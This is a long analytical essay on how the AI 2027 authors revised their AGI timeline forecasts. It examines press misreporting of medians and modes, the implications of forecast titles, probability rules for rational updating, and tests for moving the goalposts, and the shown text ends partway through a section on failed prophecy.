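In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had postponed their forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the new forecast had AI coding autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence arriving in 2034. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* described 2027 as "a central estimate" in the original scenario and also gave the 2034 date.

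The AI Futures Project published a correction that month, naming the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror among the newspapers that had made the wrong comparison. The newspapers started with 2027, which was the year in the story and roughly the authors' most likely year. They compared it with a date from the authors' new model, whose website by default showed the result with every input set to Lifland's median. They presented that date as Kokotajlo's view, although an explanation in the top left corner of the site attributed the inputs to Lifland, who had long expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did.

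Lifland adjusted the model's results by judgement, so the new date also wasn't what he believed. Nor was it the model's median, because it was calculated from the median of each input. Suppose a forecast adds up two independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking five years and a 40% chance of taking one. The median for each step is five years, so a calculation with median inputs gives ten. But both steps take five years only 36% of the time, and the median total is six years. The real model's dates for coding differed in the same direction. Median inputs gave 2032, while the median of many simulations was late 2030.

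Comparing each forecaster's median with his own earlier median gives a much smaller change than the papers reported.

| Comparison | Earlier date | January 2026 date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspapers' version | 2027, the year in the story | 2034, model output with Lifland's median inputs | About 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

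Confusing the mode with the median would have been a problem even if the papers had used the right person's forecast. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with the new medians Kokotajlo had tweeted, which makes his AGI revision look about a year larger than it was.

The papers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, and 2034 wasn't far from Lifland's own expectations. But they misattributed the date and misstated how far anyone's forecast had moved.

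The AI Futures Project shares some of the blame. It called the comparison wrong "but tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". A journalist who wanted to compare medians would have had to search old posts for them. The group responded by publishing a full history of its medians, adding a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027 and making Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the website. It also acknowledged that other readers had been confused, so careless reporting can't be the whole explanation.

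### What the title implied

The AI Futures Project also complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. The authors' probabilities show that they weren't. Whether the title suggested that they were is a separate question, and a distinction from the philosophy of language is useful for answering it.

In his lecture *Logic and Conversation*, published in 1975, Paul Grice separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it. His best-known example is a professor's reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The professor writes only that the student has excellent English and attended tutorials regularly. Any reader will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, though the letter doesn't say so, because a professor with something better to report would have reported it. Grice called this a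 conversational implicature. One mark of it is that the speaker can cancel it without contradiction, for example by adding that the student is also a superb philosopher.

The title "AI 2027" can't be true or false by itself, but someone who sees a year in the title of a forecast will naturally assume that the forecast predicts something for that year. This depends on the kind of work. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a novel, and few readers would call it a failed forecast because 1984 turned out differently. AI 2027 invited a more literal reading. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* called it a "scenario forecast" that projects the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself, in late 2027.

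Alexander's launch post strengthened the impression. He began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo had published in 2021, and joked that "He got it all right" before listing some errors, such as expecting American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 when they came in late 2022. The authors offered the success of one scenario with specific dates as a reason to take the next one seriously, so they can't fairly dismiss the new dates as mere storytelling if they turn out wrong.

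Alexander and Kokotajlo did cancel the title's implication for people who read further. Alexander subtitled his blog post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo's launch post for *AI 2027* included the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". Neither caveat contradicts the title. But the caveats work only on people who see them, and anyone who mentions the scenario has to repeat the year without having to repeat the caveats.

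Philosophers have also studied hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". In *Parenthetical Verbs* (1952), J. O. Urmson argued that speakers use such phrases to show listeners how much to rely on a statement. In *Hedged Assertion* (2020), Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk examine how a hedge weakens the speaker's commitment. On a common view, someone who flatly asserts that AGI will arrive in 2027 presents herself as knowing it, so others may ask how she knows. If she says "I think AGI will arrive in 2027", she needs only to believe it and have reasons.

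"I think AGI will arrive in 2027, but it probably won't" sounds contradictory, so "I think" doesn't suit a forecaster who gives the event a 20% chance. Alexander opens his summary of the scenario with "we think", then says without hedging that coding agents in 2027 "will finally be good enough" to set off an intelligence explosion. He continues this way through the colonization of space, and only then explains that the team didn't quite expect events to move so fast. The correction is clear and comes early in the post, but the paragraph before it expresses more confidence than most of the team had.

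### How far the authors should answer for the year

There is a good defence for setting the story in 2027. A story has to be set in some year, and readers might have treated any year as a prediction. Moving it to a median year wouldn't obviously have been more accurate. In the invented table, the median falls in 2029, but AGI has only a 9% chance of arriving that year, compared with 20% in 2027. Team members also had different medians, so no single year could have represented them all.

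Lifland gave another reason to be lenient about the story's details. He said the authors wanted to put forward specific hypotheses that others could dispute, even if some were unlikely. The AI's goals in the story, for example, had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also thought that choosing the most likely event at every step would make a scenario too uneventful. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years.

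However, Lifland counted the timeline among the most important points, on which he said the authors had tried to write what they thought most likely. He added that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. So the year was a real forecast, but its probability was well below what many readers would infer.

The authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They could have guarded against the same impression about the date by printing a few probabilities or medians beside the title.

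Lifland said that the name had drawn more attention to timelines than the team anticipated, and that the overall response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. This partly excuses the team for underestimating how widely people would repeat the year without its explanation, but it doesn't excuse the misreading, which they could have foreseen.

He also thought many people had updated in the right direction, towards the view that AGI "could happen quickly". He may be right, but someone who raised their probability of AGI by the end of 2027 from 1% to 80% would have moved in the right direction, but much too far.

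The outcome should therefore count only against the probabilities the authors gave, and they should answer separately for the impression the title made. They owed readers a correction about as prominent as the title. The paragraph they added to the foreword nine months after publication was a late step towards one.

### "Will Happen in 2027 After All"

In November 2026 the forecasters had a chance to apply what they had learned, but they titled their new forecast *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. They did not have to put a year in the title. In August Lifland and colleagues had called their update *Uplift and Revenue*, although it put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder in November 2027.

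"Looks like" is a fairly weak hedge. It would be odd to say "it looks like it will rain, but it probably won't", so the title commits the authors to a probability above 50%. Whether the post supports that depends on what they mean by "the intelligence explosion".

If Lifland and colleagues mean its beginning, when AI takes over AI research, the title fits their forecast. They all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes a comment in which Lifland said his median for this milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

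In the original scenario, though, the explosion continues until AI reaches superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best humans at every mental task. On that reading, the title overstates the forecast. The authors' range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 was 35–65%, so at least one of them thought it less likely than not. Superintelligence is a higher bar, so it can't be more likely.

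The title also leaves out the condition that nobody substantially slows AI development. Suppose "likely" means 75%, the median interpretation in Kucharski's quiz, and that a deliberate slowdown would prevent a Superhuman AI Researcher from arriving in 2027. The unconditional probability then falls below 50% if the chance of a slowdown is more than one in three. If "likely" means 60%, a chance of more than one in six is enough. The same post calls for a slowdown, which was a particular reason to mention the condition.

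"After All" is misleading in a different way, because it suggests a return to an earlier expectation. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, so he thought it would probably not happen by the end of 2027. The November forecast is bolder than the April one. The phrase also undermines the authors' complaint in January that newspapers made them sound as if they had once been confident about 2027.

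In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) reported the 35–65% range correctly but then summarized the forecast too strongly: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." Mowshowitz, who put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, worried that some people were treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. By contrast, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 used a more cautious headline than the authors' own. In *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), its headline was that a superhuman AI researcher "may" arrive next year, while the article reported that the authors considered this likely.

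Tadepalli's title has the opposite weakness. Someone who gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% chance in the November post wouldn't expect superintelligence in 2027 either, and could have used the same title. It would fit a 1% or a 45% chance of superintelligence, but many readers will take it as a dismissal. He could have avoided this by putting his probability in the title or directly below it. The AI 2027 authors could have written "Automated AI research now looks likely in 2027 unless companies slow down", which is about as short as their title, matches their forecast and is almost as alarming.

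## What honest revision requires

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later and then earlier again. They may have followed the evidence, or they may have overreacted to each piece of news. Outsiders can't easily work out what the two should have believed at each point. But probability theory limits how a reasonable person's beliefs can change over time, and anyone can check whether forecasts stay within some of these limits without being an expert on AI.

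### Today's forecast is an average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and new test results are due next month. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they will show fast progress, in which case she would raise her forecast to 61%. These numbers determine what her forecast should be if the results show slower progress. The fast-progress case contributes 0.3 × 0.61, or 18.3 of her 40 percentage points. The other 21.7 points must come from the 70% chance of slower progress, so in that case she should lower her forecast to 31% (0.217 ÷ 0.7).

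If H is the event and E is the evidence she might see, the general rule is

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability she would give H after seeing E. The right-hand side is the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007).

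A forecaster who expects her probability to average 50% next month should therefore say 50% now. She may still think a revision in one direction is more likely. In the example, she will probably lower her forecast by 9 points, but she might instead raise it by 21. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Accusers treated both fear and calm as proof of a woman's guilt. Some arguments about AI work the same way. An advocate of short timelines may treat strong benchmark results as a sign that AGI is near, and weak ones as a sign that companies are hiding their best models. A sceptic may treat weak results as proof that AI has stalled, and strong ones as proof that the benchmark was too easy. Either may be right in a given case. But someone who would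 revise a forecast in the same direction whatever the results should have revised it before seeing them.

The rule assumes a forecaster who has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs, but real forecasters find mistakes in their own reasoning. In 2025, AI 2027 moved its forecast to later dates, mostly because of a rebuilt model. No new fact about AI forced that change, so the change doesn't directly violate the rule. The rule does apply to mistakes a forecaster can anticipate. If she suspects her model gives dates that are too early, she should adjust them at once instead of waiting to find the error.

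The AI Futures Project's December post explains that Lifland adjusted the results of both of the team's models towards later dates partly for this reason. The failure that came to light in November 2026 was in the other direction, because the model had underestimated how much AI speeds up research. One such case doesn't make his adjustments unreasonable. But unknown errors can also make a forecast too late, so a forecaster who always allows for errors that make forecasts too early needs a reason.

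### Why a median moves when nothing happens

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2027", but not to a median date. Every month without AGI rules out some early dates, so the median usually moves later even if the forecaster learns nothing else.

In the simplest case, a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median arrival date is therefore always about 3.1 years away.

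| Start of year, if AGI has not arrived | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Early 2028 | 49% |
| 2026 | Early 2029 | 36% |
| 2027 | Early 2030 | 20% |
| 2028 | Early 2031 | 0% |

Her median moves back a year every year, although she never changes her mind about how AI works. The last column satisfies the conservation rule. At the start of 2025, she sees a 20% chance of AGI within the year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 80% chance of no AGI, which would lower it to 36%. The weighted average is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36, or 49%.

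The median doesn't balance in this way even when the average includes the case where AGI arrives. If AGI arrives during 2025, the date becomes about the middle of that year. If it doesn't, her median moves to early 2029. The weighted average of these dates is 3.4 years after the start of 2025, compared with 3.1 years for her original median. So she can expect her median to move later on average without being inconsistent.

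This forecaster would deserve the joke that AGI is always a few years away, but a critic couldn't call her incoherent. A better criticism is that each year without AGI shifts the likelihood ratio in favor of a rival who gave it a smaller yearly chance.

Few forecasters believe in a constant yearly chance of AGI. A common alternative is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The wait then can't be negative, but it may be very long. Suppose that at the start of April 2025 a forecaster's median wait was 3.75 years, which put her median date at the start of 2029, and the standard deviation of the wait's natural logarithm was 0.8.

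By the end of 2026, 1.75 years have passed. The chance she originally gave to AGI by then depends on how far 1.75 years lies below the median on the logarithmic scale:

(ln 1.75 − ln 3.75) / 0.8 ≈ −0.953

On the normal curve, 17.0% of the probability lies below this point, so 83.0% remains if AGI hasn't arrived. Half of that is 41.5%. Her new median is therefore the date by which she had originally given AGI a 17.0% + 41.5% = 58.5% chance. This is 0.215 standard deviations above the old median:

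3.75 × e^(0.8 × 0.215) ≈ 4.45 years

That moves her forecast to September 2029, more than eight months later than before, although she has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2027 falls from 35% to 22%.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his three and a half years later. Waiting explains very little of either change. With the same kind of curve and their April medians, nine months of waiting would have moved Kokotajlo's median by about six weeks and Lifland's by little more than a week. Even a constant yearly chance of AGI would account for only nine months. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier, although waiting alone would have moved them later.

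The difference between six weeks and one week matters for sceptics too. The later someone's median, the less waiting should change it. A sceptic whose median has moved from 2060 to 2062 can't explain the change by two uneventful years, unless he thinks the yearly chance of AGI is close to constant.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the conservation rule into a statistical test that compares how much a person's probability moves with how much certainty the person gains. The tester doesn't need to know what the right forecast was.

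The uncertainty of a probability *p* can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Movement can be measured as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For a person who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. Suppose someone's probability changes from *p* to *r*. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

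(*r* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *r*(1 − *r*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *r*)

Before the new evidence arrives, *p* is known and the average value of *r* must be *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability of two heads. She starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

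Someone whose probabilities keep swinging but who never becomes more certain will usually show more movement than this. Overreaction to new evidence increases movement, as does base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to earlier beliefs. Movement is reduced by underreaction, or by a strong enough tendency to read new evidence as confirming one's existing view.

Augenblick and Rabin then applied the test to real forecasts. More than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and on average their probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Forecasters who moved more than others on one question tended to do so on other questions too. Probabilities from an algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly less than justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall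 in uncertainty were nearly equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

The following invented path for "AGI by the end of 2027" goes down and then up, much as the AI 2027 authors' forecasts did.

| Forecast | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | | 0.2400 |
| Second | 25% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| Third | 15% | 0.0100 | 0.1275 |
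| Fourth | 30% | 0.0225 | 0.2100 |
| Fifth | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |

The total movement over the four revisions is 0.095. The forecaster's uncertainty is 0.01 higher than when she started, so the excess movement is 0.105.

This is weak evidence against her. If a rational forecaster starts at 40%, her total movement until the question is settled should average 0.24. It can therefore exceed 4.8 at most 5% of the time, so a total above 4.8 would be grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that she is rational at the usual 5% level. She has reached 0.095. Even if the question is now settled in a single jump from 50%, her total will be only 0.345. Augenblick and Rabin derive lower thresholds, but they suspect that the true threshold for a forecaster who starts at 50% is still around 1.3. For averaging over many paths, they recommend a data set with a total movement of at least 3, which would take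 about 32 paths like this one.

The test also can't catch someone who hardly changes his forecast on a single question. A sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance in every quarterly update will look disciplined whether he is weighing the evidence or ignoring it. If AGI then arrives, he jumps from 5% to 100%, and his movement is 19 times his initial uncertainty. A rational forecaster who says 5% ends up there only one time in 20.

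The test doesn't work on dates either. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person if the range of possible values is wide enough. Someone who thinks AGI could take two centuries may reasonably move their expected date back and forth between 2028 and 2034. To judge such swings, a tester also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each update, and a forecaster who publishes only a single date doesn't provide that.

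### What the AI 2027 authors' probabilities allow

The AI 2027 authors have mostly published medians, but they have sometimes given probabilities for nearly the same event at different times.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier probability | Later probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 30% (2018) | 40% (early 2020) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder by about mid-2027 | 10% (December 2025) | 10% (August 2026) |
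| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | 50% (August 2026) | Over 50% (November 2026) |
| The team | AGI before 2028 | Roughly 20% (April 2025) | 35–65% (November 2026) |

The 20% figure is a loose reading of Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten. His "80th percentile" remark there described the pace of the whole story, not just AGI.

A rise from 20% to 35% or even 65% isn't suspicious by itself, because neither need be rare for a rational forecaster. If she is at 20% now, her possible later forecasts must average 20%. The cases where she reaches 65% contribute their probability times 0.65 to that average, so their probability can't be more than 0.20 ÷ 0.65, or 31%. By the same argument, she would reach 35% at most 57% of the time.

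However, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 didn't rise steadily. The AI Futures Project's forecast history shows that his AGI median was 2027 until January 2025, which implies a probability of at least 50%. When he moved his median to 2028 a month later, the probability fell below 50%, and it was surely a good deal lower by January 2026, when his median was December 2030. By November it was back in the range of 35–65%. This path has the same shape as the invented one, so it also leans towards excess movement, but one path can't establish it.

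The test can't detect anything in Kokotajlo's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. He started at 50%, where 2*p* − 1 is zero, so movement equals the change in uncertainty whatever probability he gives next.

Lifland's forecast stayed at 10%, which was a small upward revision. Eight months without an Automated Coder should have lowered it to about 8%, so he must have seen something that made up the difference. His larger revision came in November. A smooth curve through his published percentiles puts the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 15% in his December 2025 forecast and 20% in his August 2026 forecast. In November he thought an even harder milestone would probably arrive by then, so his figure must have passed 50%. A rational forecaster goes from 20% to 50% at most 40% of the time. Part of the rise may also reflect a change in the question, because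 the August and November forecasts explicitly assumed that nobody would slow AI down.

We can't tell from any of these numbers whether the forecasters were rational. It makes more sense to ask whether the evidence justified the November revision.

### Was the November revision too large?

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Moving from 20% to 50% therefore requires evidence that is four times as likely if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't. If METR's report was only twice as likely, a forecaster at 20% should have moved only to 33%.

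Four is not too high a figure for a finding that progress at a leading company has doubled, mainly because of AI. The August model also offers some support for it. In the few runs (under 4%) with a speed-up as large as the one the authors later inferred from METR's report, a Superhuman AI Researcher usually followed very soon. The authors had therefore, in effect, already calculated what they should believe if someone reported such a speed-up.

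An invented example shows how a large revision can fit the conservation rule. Suppose the model gave a 30% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and a 90% chance in the 4% of runs with a large speed-up. Those runs contribute 3.6 percentage points to the 30%, so the other runs must average 27.5%. A forecaster who relied on this model should have expected a 96% chance of lowering her forecast by 2.5 points and a 4% chance of raising it by 60. If she then learned that the large speed-up had happened, she would be wrong to raise her forecast only a little.

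Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast less than the model implied, since they did not adopt the February 2027 median from the runs that matched METR's estimate. This was sensible, because a result that was so unlikely under the model is also a reason to distrust the model.

The case for overreaction depends on how reliable METR's report was. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one critic of intelligence-explosion scenarios wrote that the report "is missing too much", and even Cotra, who was alarmed by it, called for far more and better evidence. Readers who trust METR can treat its conclusion as a summary of the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they should allow for mistakes that outsiders cannot catch.

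In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. This could count for or against the forecasters, because the usual mistake would be to revise the forecast too little if METR's report was strong evidence, and too much if it was a noisy estimate from one company.

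Base-rate neglect would be a more specific explanation. In *Base-Rate Neglect* (2019), Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin model people who give their earlier beliefs too little weight, and find that their beliefs follow the most recent signals. The forecasters' revisions partly fit this pattern. They moved their forecasts later after a study found that AI slowed some programmers down, earlier after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them, and much earlier after METR's report. But a forecaster who weighs earlier beliefs and new evidence correctly also revises when news arrives, so matching each revision to a news item can't distinguish base-rate neglect from sound updating.

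The authors' treatment of opposing evidence is more telling. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters should now prioritize data on real work inside AI companies over models built without it. A fair revision has to weigh his figures along with METR's. His figures don't contradict METR's, but they are a good reason to keep the chance of full automation in 2027 well below certainty, as the authors' range for AGI does.

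### Or too late?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that anyone who made a major update after METR's report was probably wise to do so, but must have made a mistake earlier. After the AI 2027 team published its update, he again said that people should have made many of these updates months before. He had made only minor updates himself, because METR's report matched what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

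Some of the evidence was public before METR's report. Mowshowitz points out that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Documentation for another model put it at about 1.7, against the 1.9 that METR later reported. Anyone who had fully taken in the 1.7 figure would have learned little from the 1.9 alone. METR's main additions were its judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration and its failure to find any bottleneck that would soon stop it.

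The timing weakens the charge. Opus 5.5 came out after the authors' August forecasts, so they were six weeks late on that item rather than many months. They revise roughly every quarter, and a forecaster who waits for the next scheduled update isn't necessarily ignoring the news. But they could have posted an interim probability in September.

Lifland and Kokotajlo had less excuse for discounting an earlier piece of evidence, because they produced it themselves. In February 2026 they wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that if progress continued at the pace they had measured, about 65% of the scenario's, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Yet their medians for an Automated Coder at the time were late 2029 and early 2032. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which is a real reason for later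 dates, but they underestimated how much AI's own help with research would speed up progress.

Kokotajlo had largely caught up by August, when his median for an Automated Coder was November 2027. Lifland's was still January 2030, so the charge of lateness applies mainly to him.

The direction of successive revisions gives some further support, because someone who reacts too little each time will tend to keep moving the same way. From February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date later four times and then earlier three times, changing direction once in six opportunities. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, he would have changed direction at most once about 11% of the time. Lifland's earlier record is more one-sided. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, although the passage of time without AGI would by itself have moved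 it later. By 2024 he had some reason to suspect that his next revision would also be earlier, and to make part of it at once.

This pattern has an innocent explanation too. If AGI really is near, a forecaster who begins at 2060 will see mostly evidence for earlier dates, even if he weighs each item correctly. He couldn't have predicted this run of evidence, because he didn't know AGI was near. The count also uses medians, which the conservation rule doesn't cover, and it is a search for a pattern in data that are already known.

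Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and Todd counted his own forecasts among the failures. By his account, only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. So if the AI 2027 forecasters were late, most sceptics were even later. Sceptics who have watched AI exceed their expectations for 18 months have the same duty to ask whether their next revision is already predictable.

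It is easy to tell others after a surprising report that they should have seen it coming, so a fair comparison would use the probabilities that Mowshowitz and the forecasters gave in the summer for the same milestone by the same date. His complaint is also complicated by his present view. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so he thinks the forecasters were late and have now gone slightly too far. Both may be true, since someone who has ignored several small warnings can easily overreact to a large one.

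The available evidence better supports the view that the authors revised too late than the view that they overreacted. Their own grading pointed to earlier dates nine months before they accepted them, whereas the claim that they went too far in November depends on how much weight METR's hidden evidence deserves. Their next revisions will help settle this. Forecasters who overreact also move in both directions, so the AI Futures Project's introduction to its April update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", doesn't rule out overreaction. If the authors soon drift back towards their August dates without much new evidence, they probably overreacted, but if they keep having to move their dates earlier, they are still reacting too slowly.

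They could make either failure much easier to see by giving the probability of the same event in every update, such as AGI by the end of 2027, and by stating now what that probability would become if METR's next estimate of the speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

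## When a revision moves the goalposts

Conservation of expected evidence constrains a forecaster only while she keeps forecasting the same event. If she can redefine AGI after each new model, or quote her median date one year and her modal date the next, she can always avoid being shown wrong. Critics call this moving the goalposts, which means changing what would count as success or failure to protect a claim from a test it was going to fail.

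A forecaster who postpones her date for AGI moves the goalposts if she then behaves as though her earlier forecast had never existed or had been about something else. Postponing the date isn't enough by itself. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a year later lowers this to 10%. Both forecasts are on record, anyone can score them when 2027 ends, and the revision doesn't change the first one's score.

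### Fair and unfair rescues

The philosopher Imre Lakatos noticed that scientists rarely drop a good theory when a prediction fails. In a 1970 essay on scientific research programmes, he described a "hard core" of ideas that researchers decline to question and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust instead. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

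Both were attempts to save Newton's theory, so trying to save a theory can't be wrong in itself. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what has already happened. His example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had led people to expect the first socialist revolution in an advanced industrial country. Marxists could explain why it came in Russia, but only afterwards.

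Lakatos accepted that supporters could stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, as long as they did not deny its poor record.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when they turn out wrong. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. The experts typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock compared their results with those of well-read amateurs and of simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts did hardly better than the amateurs and worse than the better rules. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain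 did not happen. Experts who explained most things by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially on long-range questions in their own field.

In part of the study, Tetlock asked the experts beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. These answers fixed the likelihood ratios in advance, so he could calculate how much each expert should change their mind afterwards. Experts whose predictions failed usually changed their minds much less than they should have. They said the conditions for the forecast had not held, an outside shock had intervened, or the event had very nearly happened. Some called politics unpredictable, said they had made the right mistake, or pointed out that improbable things sometimes occur. Others said they were "just off on timing", as someone who had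 expected Quebec to leave Canada could do by replying that it still would.

Any of these defences may be true in a given case. Tetlock was suspicious because experts who had been wrong often said they had almost been right, while those who had been right seldom said they had come close to being wrong.

"Just off on timing" is a particularly weak defence of a timeline, because a timeline is only a prediction about timing. If someone confidently forecasts AGI for 2027 and it arrives in 2035, the forecast was wrong, even though he was right that AGI would arrive.

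Lakatos and Tetlock suggest four tests for a revised forecast:

- Is it about the same event? If the forecaster has switched milestones, she should give a new date for the old one, or an old date for the new one, so that people can compare them.
- Does it use the same statistic, such as a median compared with a median?
- Does the reason for the change also bind her when it is inconvenient? She can show this by having followed the same kind of evidence in the other direction, or by having said beforehand what would change her mind.
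- Does she admit the earlier error, stating what she used to think?

Failing one of these doesn't prove bad faith. A forecaster may have good reason to replace a badly defined milestone, for example, but readers then need a way to connect the two forecasts.

### The case against the AI 2027 authors

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his estimate was now around 2030. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as an admission that the scenario had been a fantasy. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" soon after it appeared. By his account, Vice President Vance had mentioned it, The New York Times had praised it, and popular podcasts had carried its ideas to Washington but had refused him a chance to reply. He thought America had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy, on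 the belief that AGI was close. He also thought the scenario worked as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on that belief.

Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was furious that people had sold him "a bill of goods". Krishnan worked on a national framework for regulating AI until he left at the end of June 2026, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He was the sort of reader who might act on a forecast, and he couldn't undo any such actions when the forecasters changed their minds.

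The dates strengthen the complaint. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and about 2030 in November, so it slipped by about three years in ten months. Meanwhile the story stayed the same: AI automates coding, then AI research, and then improves itself very quickly. In Lakatos's terms, the forecasters protected the story by adjusting the date. If they can do this whenever progress is slower than they expected, they can always say they were "just off on timing", and no delay will ever count against the story.

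FutureSearch helped write the timelines forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario and expected a Superhuman Coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. After the others moved to later dates, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) took the change as light evidence that the company had erred in the right direction. But it accepted that the others would still have been closer if AI took off in 2029 or 2032.

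### The comparison with failed prophecy

People who regard AGI as a secular apocalypse sometimes compare its forecasters to a small religious group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, believed that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group under false pretences, along with paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they described how several predicted pickup times passed without a saucer, until Martin said she had received a message that the flood had been cancelled because the group had spread so much light. They reported that the believers then became more convinced and started looking for converts. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with what one has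 seen.

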